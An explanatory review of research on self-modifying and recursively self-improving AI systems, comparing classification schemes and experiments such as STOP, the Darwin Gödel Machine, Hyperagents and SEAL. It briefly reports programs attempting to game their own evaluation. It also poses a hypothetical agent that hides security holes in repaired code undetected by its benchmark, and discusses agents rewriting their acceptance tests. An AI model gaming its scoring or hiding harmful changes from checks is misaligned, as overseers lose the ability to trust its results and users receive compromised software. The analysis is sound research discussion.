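Suppose a robot has four actions (left, right, grab and release) and faces a task that takes twelve of them in the right order. There are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. If the task is really one three-action routine repeated four times, and the robot has already turned that routine into a single new action, it needs a sequence of only four actions. With five actions to choose from, there are 625 such sequences. The new action shrinks the search by a factor of about 27,000 but doesn't let the robot do anything it couldn't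 do before, so the difference is entirely in efficiency, as with Szegedy's objection in 2002.

At level three, the robot might save time by changing its search to skip any sequence in which "right" comes straight after "left", since the two cancel out. But if it makes the rule too broad and skips every sequence that contains both actions, it can no longer solve a task that needs both.

Thórisson and colleagues expected this sort of trade-off. They wrote that a system with more levels is more flexible, but less stable and harder to analyse. Without good principles to guide it, a self-programming system may do worse than an ordinary one because it has more ways to go wrong. They still thought AGI needed self-programming, since they doubted anyone could write by hand a program that adapts to a wide enough range of situations. They gave arguments for these claims but no measurements. Eurisko's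 record is consistent with the warning about stability, though it's only one case.

They also recommended building AGI from very small components, because a system can't easily model a large block whose inner workings it can't inspect. Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko.

### Parameters and virtual machines

Thórisson and colleagues didn't count parameter tuning as self-programming, because it doesn't compose a program out of actions. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. They did count reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and the resulting policy is its program. But many such systems store their policy as a table of numbers or as the weights of a neural network and learn by adjusting those numbers, so tuning their parameters also writes their program.

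Their treatment of C4.5, a learning algorithm that uses examples to build a classification procedure, has a similar problem. They agreed that C4.5 produces a program but excluded it partly because it can't adapt when its inputs go beyond the limits its programmer set. That is a reasonable criticism of C4.5, but it is irrelevant to whether C4.5 builds a program.

Another reason not to count most neural network training as self-modification is that the network doesn't decide on it. People choose the data and when to train, and an outside procedure changes the weights. If a system chose its own training data and decided when to train on them, it would be much more natural to say that it modified itself. This criterion accounts for the "self" in self-modification, but it doesn't measure depth, because a system could choose a trivial change and its programmers could impose a drastic one.

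The levels also depend on the choice of virtual machine, a term Thórisson and colleagues used for any layer with its own set of actions. A program on one layer can be data on another, and they acknowledged this by defining actions and programs only relative to a given layer. But the three levels then don't settle Goertzel's example of the ten processes, because the level assigned to identical code could depend on who wrote it. People supplied the processes in both of his systems, so replacing them could count as level three in both. If system A had instead built the same ten programs itself from the operating system's actions, revising them would be level one.

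Two of the editorial's other distinctions are more useful for recursive self-improvement. Thórisson and colleagues asked of each technique whether a finished program can serve as an action in other programs. It can in genetic programming, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, as they described it, a program contains only basic actions. This determines whether a system can build one improvement on another, an ability Haase had found missing in AM. They also asked whether a system judges a program before or after running it, which matters because a system that judges programs only by running them must risk running bad ones. Genetic programming judges a program after running it, a search through possible states does so beforehand, and reinforcement learning does both.

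### Sorting by results, or by layer

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted self-changing software mainly by what the changes achieve. Self-modification changes a program without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes a program better at its job. Recursive self-improvement also makes it better at improving itself, and can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one.

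These classes avoid most of the trouble over code and data, but we can apply them only once we know what a change led to. Eurisko's swaps of EQ and EQUAL were all the same kind of edit, yet they belong in different classes because only a few of them helped. The rule it wrote after its mistake with H12 counts as recursive self-improvement. The classes are definitions, so they are no evidence that any program will reach the recursive class or improve much further once it does.

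Alexey Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* (2018) returned to sorting changes by the part of the system they affect. The main levels are hardware, learning, code and goals. Returns diminish within each level, but Turchin thought that gains across the sublevels could combine into a large gain even without recursion.

The size of the total gain depends on how the sublevels' gains combine. If each of thirty sublevels makes the system 20% better and the gains multiply, the system becomes 1.2^30, or about 237, times better. If each sublevel accounts for a thirtieth of the running time and becomes 20% faster, the whole system is only 20% faster. Gains from faster chips and better algorithms usually multiply, because the algorithm runs on the chip, but gains from speeding up two separate parts of a program don't. Turchin's model has no measured gains for the sublevels, so it shows that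 a large total gain is possible but not that it is likely.

He also thought that deeper changes carry more risk. This is most plausible for goals, since a mistake there affects how the system uses all its other abilities. It is less convincing as a rule for every level. Replacing a chip with a faster one that runs the same instructions changes the bottom layer, but it's usually much safer than letting a program learn from bad data.

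More recent surveys mostly concern self-evolving agents, programs that are built around a language model and change with experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao et al., 2025) divides the field by what changes, when it changes and how. An agent might change its model, its memory and prompts, its tools or its overall architecture, either during a task or between tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang et al., 2025) separates the agent system from the optimiser that improves it.

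Neither way of dividing the field requires a boundary between learning and self-programming. A list of components helps engineers, who need to know which file or network to change. But the list alone doesn't show whether an agent can also change its optimiser, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement was about.

### One agent under three schemes

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in software. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and handles its output. It repairs 40% of the bugs it receives. We can compare three changes it might make to itself, each from this same starting point:

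- It trains the model's weights on its own successful repairs, which raises the rate to 55%.
- It adds a note to a file that it reads before every task, with an instruction to run the tests after each edit. The rate rises to 50%.
- It rewrites its acceptance test. The old version tried each proposed change on 10 bugs, and the new one uses 200. The rate stays at 40% for now.

| Change | Goertzel's formula | Levels of Thórisson and colleagues | Turchin's levels |
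|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the weights | High | Not self-programming | Learning |
| Adds the note | Moderate | Level one, or none | Learning |
| Rewrites the acceptance test | Near zero at first | Level three | Code |

The schemes differ most on the weights and the acceptance test. Training the weights scores high on Goertzel's formula because it raised the agent's ability and the weights are highly critical, meaning that most large changes to them would ruin the agent. Thórisson and colleagues would exclude it as parameter tuning. They would put the new acceptance test at their deepest level because it changes the principles by which the agent revises itself. It scores almost zero on Goertzel's formula because the agent repairs no more bugs than before.

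That low score is misleading. With 10 bugs, luck typically moves a measured rate of 40% by about 15 percentage points either way, so the old test could easily have missed the 10-point gain from the note. With 200 bugs, luck moves it by only about 3.5 points. Over the next few months, the new test could help the agent more than the other two changes combined. Goertzel's formula could capture this benefit if we measured over those months, but he didn't specify how long to measure. Yampolskiy's classes have the same difficulty, since the rewrite counts only as modification on the first day and becomes recursive self-improvement only if later changes are better because of it.

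The note is hard to classify for a different reason. The interpreter that runs the scaffold treats it only as text, so by that standard adding it isn't self-programming. But the language model follows the note as an instruction, so it works like a short program built from actions the agent already has. Because the model treats ordinary sentences as instructions, the line between data and program is even harder to draw than it was in Lisp.

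### Using criticality as a warning

Goertzel suggested that an AGI could learn which of its features are most critical to its intelligence, then take more care when changing those or back itself up first. He also pointed out that its designers might not notice when it was programming itself. An AGI might invent mental processes that become more fundamental to its thinking than anything its programmers wrote. If so, a safety rule that protects only the original source code would leave some of the system's most important parts unprotected.

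Criticality seems a better guide to where caution is needed than the programming language of an edit, but it has a serious gap because it measures only intelligence. Suppose the agent changes its note so that it hides a security hole in every program it repairs. It still fixes as many bugs as before, so this very harmful change has a criticality of zero on a test of repairs. More generally, a system can be equally good at achieving many different goals, and testing that ability won't reveal which one it is now pursuing. Turchin's separate level for goals deals with this better than the formula does, although in this case the harmful goal would be in a text file.

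Goertzel ended his paper unsure whether self-programming was an important idea for AGI. He thought the main question was whether a system needs special learning mechanisms for its most critical features or can use the same ones for everything. OpenCog's design rested on the assumption that it could use the same ones. Eurisko's design rested on the same assumption until Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying some of its own code.

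## Tests with programs that use a language model to rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

Language models that write code made it possible to test Goertzel's idea of using the same mechanisms for everything, because one model can work both on a task and on the program that manages the task. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code, a utility function that scores the code, and a language model. The first improver, which they wrote by hand, prompts the model for several better versions of the code and returns the highest-scoring one.

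An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if there is a way to score it. Zelikman and colleagues let the improver loose on a set of tasks and took the average score of the results, which they called its meta-utility. Each round then works like this:

next improver = current improver (meta-utility, current improver, language model)

The new improver runs the next round. As in Eurisko, the same code works at both the object level and the meta level. Because the model's weights don't change, Zelikman and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement. The tasks and the meta-utility also stay fixed.

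Their main test was a puzzle with a hidden set of positions in a string of ten bits. Each string is labelled by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, but some labels are wrong. From a list of labelled strings, a program has to predict the correct labels of new ones. The puzzle is solvable because there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions, but the program has little time.

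Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three models could rewrite the same code, so access to the modification procedure helped only a model that could edit it well. Eurisko had a similar problem with its control code.

One of the better improvers also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On 3-SAT, where a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a task about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at outside tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, so later versions can be worse than earlier ones. Some of the programs in these experiments also included attempts to game their own evaluation.

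STOP is close to the toy model that Mahoney asked for in 2008, except that it relies on an outside test.

### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs. The starting agent is a simple Python program built around a frozen language model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. It fixes bugs in other software and can use the same skill to change its own code.

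A round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent adds this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is worse than its parent's.

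The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent. Unlike the six-line search program, this system can therefore build on a worse version. On one benchmark, the best agent's line of ancestors included two drops in score.

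On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Some shrinkage is expected, because an agent that scores highest out of many on 50 tasks has probably had some luck.

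The agents' edits were mostly sensible engineering. The agents learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to try several fixes for a bug and have a model choose the best one. On SWE-bench, the result performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organizers had checked, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

### Freezing the improver

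Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so the agents it edited improved while it stayed the same. Another had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A third always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
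| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second row is a direct test of Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Letting the improver change helped, but the fixed improver still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, roughly 60% in both cases. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more. The agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so this supports Baum's view that a well-designed fixed layer can contribute a lot.

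Changing the improver also seems to have made it more reliable. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Almost half of the full system's self-modifications still destroyed the ability that the agent needed to make another one. The archive limited the damage from these failures because it kept the parent agent.

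One run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the frozen version cost about $10,000, so some of the difference in scores could come from the extra spending. On Polyglot, the gap between 38% and 28% is only five tasks. Three repeats of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap is probably more than luck, although the frozen version may vary more from run to run.

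Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements are general, since they carry over to other language models. The evidence for this is mixed. The best SWE-bench agent, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini, solved 33.3% of the full benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0% for the starting agent. Many of its edits may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude didn't have.

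### Making the modification procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite the code that carries out an improvement, but not the instructions for deciding what to improve, which the researchers wrote for coding. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks will get better at modifying itself. This is plausible if the tasks are programming, but not if they are writing poetry.

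Jenny Zhang, who led that work, tried to remove both limits in a follow-up. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent works on the assigned tasks, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It can change its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and number of calls to the language model. The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

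This extra freedom brought no visible benefit on coding. The score on the same 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, slightly less than with the original system. The result is still decent, since nobody had tailored the new system to coding.

The more important tests used two other tasks. In the first, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, a formula that gives a simulated four-legged robot points as it learns to move. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they wrote one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

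| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in the paper-review column is weaker evidence for an editable procedure than it first appears, because most of it could come from fixing the format of the answers. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers weren't in the required format. Another agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, which implies that the conferences had accepted about half of them. An agent that guessed at random in the required format would therefore score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the format was part of the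 early improvement.

In this column, the frozen meta agent mainly failed at a simple programming job, which shows that it was a poor improver but not that every fixed improver would do badly. The last row is a better guide to how well a fixed improver can do, because people rewrote the fixed instructions to suit the new tasks. The editable system saved the researchers some work, but its lead over this adapted version was not statistically significant.

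The robot task is a fairer test of the frozen meta agent, because the starting agent sometimes produced a working reward. The editable version still did better, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two medians don't overlap. With five runs of each version, the evidence could hardly be stronger. But the absolute gain is modest. Simply rewarding the robot for height makes it stand up straight, which scores 0.348, while the better agents wrote rewards that made it jump.

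Some of the most useful changes to the modification procedure were quite shallow. In several runs, the meta agent started to keep a file of notes on which versions had done well and why. In one set of notes, it wrote that a new prompt had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, with an accuracy of only 52%. It attributed this to an over-correction in the previous round and planned stricter criteria for rejection. These notes resemble the rules that Eurisko wrote after its bad edit to H12. Each note is only stored text, but it functions as part of the modification procedure.

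### Taking the improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a meta agent that had improved on paper review and robot rewards would also be better at improving programs for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems on a four-grade scale. They transferred different parts of the evolved programs and gave each combination 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The meta agent did not change during those rounds, so any difference had to come from what it had learned earlier.

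| Part transferred | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0, 0, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The clearest result in any of these experiments is that a better modification procedure helped in every run, on a kind of task it had not been used on before, while better task-solving code helped only a little and unreliably. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit when Zhang and colleagues transferred them. In the growth equation from Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, r is how much discoveries strengthen the improver, and the gains from the better modification procedure put r clearly above zero.

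The formatting problem affects this test too. The starting grader scored zero because the scoring program could not read its output, so the evolved meta agents may have been mainly good at noticing and fixing that. Running the starting grader with only its format repaired would help show how much of the 0.62 is due to that fix.

In longer runs of 200 rounds with an editable meta agent, the system reached a median score of 0.640 when it began with the evolved programs and 0.610 when it began from scratch, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Beginning with a good improver apparently saved time early on, but the runs that began from scratch evolved their own and nearly caught up. The evolved meta agent had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds while frozen, so letting it keep improving itself for 200 rounds added almost nothing.

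If the gains were compounding, the runs with a head start should have pulled further ahead. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The test may have had little room for improvement, since an expert-designed grader scored 0.670. When the system began from that grader, it reached 0.700, and on the full benchmark it raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%. A task with more room would test compounding better.

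### Smaller gains and failed runs

Later work has mostly found smaller benefits. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts a change as improving the procedure only if the changed procedure governs later attempts at improvement. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a test that meets this criterion. In one version, each revised coding agent makes the next revision, and in the other the initial agent makes all of them. Using the initial agent throughout lowered the average success rate on SWE-bench by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. With GPT, the version using the initial agent was slightly ahead in one of the family lines.

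The corresponding gap for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 11 points. One possible explanation for the difference is that newer models are already good at editing agents, which leaves less for a rewritten improver to add. This is a guess, because the systems also differ in other ways. In the same experiment, removing the records of earlier attempts lowered scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points. For these agents, access to those records helped about as much as the ability to rewrite the improver.

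Unequal computing budgets are a further problem. Suppose an agent fixes a given bug 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. If it makes three attempts and can recognize a correct one, its success rate rises to about 66%, even though its method of fixing bugs is no better. Self-modifying agents often discover this trick, and a comparison by number of rounds ignores the computation used for the extra attempts. The *Hyperagents* experiments also count rounds rather than computation. According to *Dalek* (2026), a group led by a different Wang from the one who worked on the learning theorems compared systems on equal budgets and found that automatic rewriting of the scaffold did not consistently beat using more computation on each task, and that its gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

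An outside group also had trouble running the published *Hyperagents* code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits, so the group switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the original researchers had used for most of their tasks. These failures fit the pattern from STOP, where a self-modifying program's edits helped only if its model was good enough. The group also had to fix an accidental leak of the answer key. Someone should check whether the leak affected the original scores.

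Other designs address how to choose the next parent agent. An agent that fixes bugs well may produce poor descendants, much as a good improver in STOP could be bad at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea of valuing a rewrite by what it eventually leads to.

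Other agents change while they are running. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent inspects its current code, replaces parts of it in memory, and then calls the new version of itself. Access to the running program doesn't by itself make the agent's improver better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that such agents may still use a fixed procedure to generate and judge their modifications.

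Szegedy's 2002 objection also reappears in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which shows that if an agent's resources are fixed, including its language model and its sources of feedback, a single unchanging program could simulate the growth of the archive and every edit to the improver. An editable procedure therefore doesn't let the Darwin Gödel Machine compute anything new in principle. But the experiments measure how good an agent the system finds in 50 or 100 rounds.

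### Models that change their own weights

The systems described so far do not change the language model itself, although they rely on it for most of their reasoning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SEAL that changes the model's weights. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which may contain training examples and settings for the training process. Ordinary training on these examples then changes the weights permanently. For instance, a model that reads a passage about a new bridge might list facts that follow from the passage, train on the list, and later answer questions about the bridge without seeing the passage.

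In SEAL, an outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that lead to better performance after training. The self-edits change the same weights that hold the skill of writing them, so the model can get better at improving itself. SEAL therefore has at least some strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. It also partly answers the complaint that a neural network doesn't decide on its own training, because the model writes the training data, but people still designed the loop and chose the tasks and the reward.

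SEAL gives a model only limited control over changes to its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but both SEAL and this follow-up limit self-edits to training data and settings, and a fixed procedure updates the weights. The model can therefore change the most important part of the system, but it has less freedom over how to do so than Hyperagents has over its scaffold. The old schemes of levels tended to merge the depth of a change with the system's freedom in making it.

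*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the model writes code that alters its weights without any training process, reward model or stronger teacher. An acceptance test then compares the edited model with the original on the same problems and with the same random seeds.

Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose they both attempt 200 problems and differ on only 20, of which the edited model gets 15 right and the original gets 5. This puts the edited model ahead by 5 percentage points. If the edit had no real effect, a split at least this favourable would occur about 2% of the time. If the models had instead attempted separate sets of 200 problems, with scores near 50%, luck alone would typically produce a gap of that size. Even with paired testing, about two of every 100 useless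 edits would pass at this standard on average, so the surviving edits would need another check on fresh problems.

### The parts that people still control

The systems differ a good deal in what they can change:

| System | Model weights | Scaffold | Modification procedure | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Fixed scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed |
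| Hyperagents | Fixed | Editable | Editable, except the choice of parents | Fixed |
| SEAL | Change through training | None | Model writes the data, fixed method applies them | Fixed reward |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. Zhang and colleagues put the scoring outside the agents' control for safety, to stop agents from gaming it and to keep the runs comparable. These are good reasons, but as a result the experiments provide very little evidence about agents that change their own standard of judgement, the change that stood out most in the formal work. One exception is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators together with its agents, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). A rising score in such a system could mean better agents or easier evaluators, and telling them apart would take a separate fixed test.

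In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let their agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, a deeper change to the search process than any other in their work. The agents began with random choice and soon came up with versions of a well-known method that favours options with high scores or few previous tries. The average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

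The frozen language model also limits what these experiments can show. A better scaffold can get more out of a model, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own ability restricts the whole system. When progress levels off, the cause may be diminishing returns from self-improvement, or the scaffold may already be getting most of what it can from that particular model. To distinguish between these explanations, an agent would have to improve the model too. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much computation. Ord's observation that AI already helps write the code for new AI systems concerns this larger loop, in which people at the companies still take part. None of the experiments here measures how fast that loop runs.

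These tests provide even less evidence about risk. The agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can affect, and nobody had to approve each edit. People chose the model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds, and they could inspect the record of changes. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour by the Darwin Gödel Machine, but this was their own assessment, and they selected agents for their coding scores, which wouldn't reveal a hidden security hole. None of these groups gave the same agent access to different layers and compared the damage.
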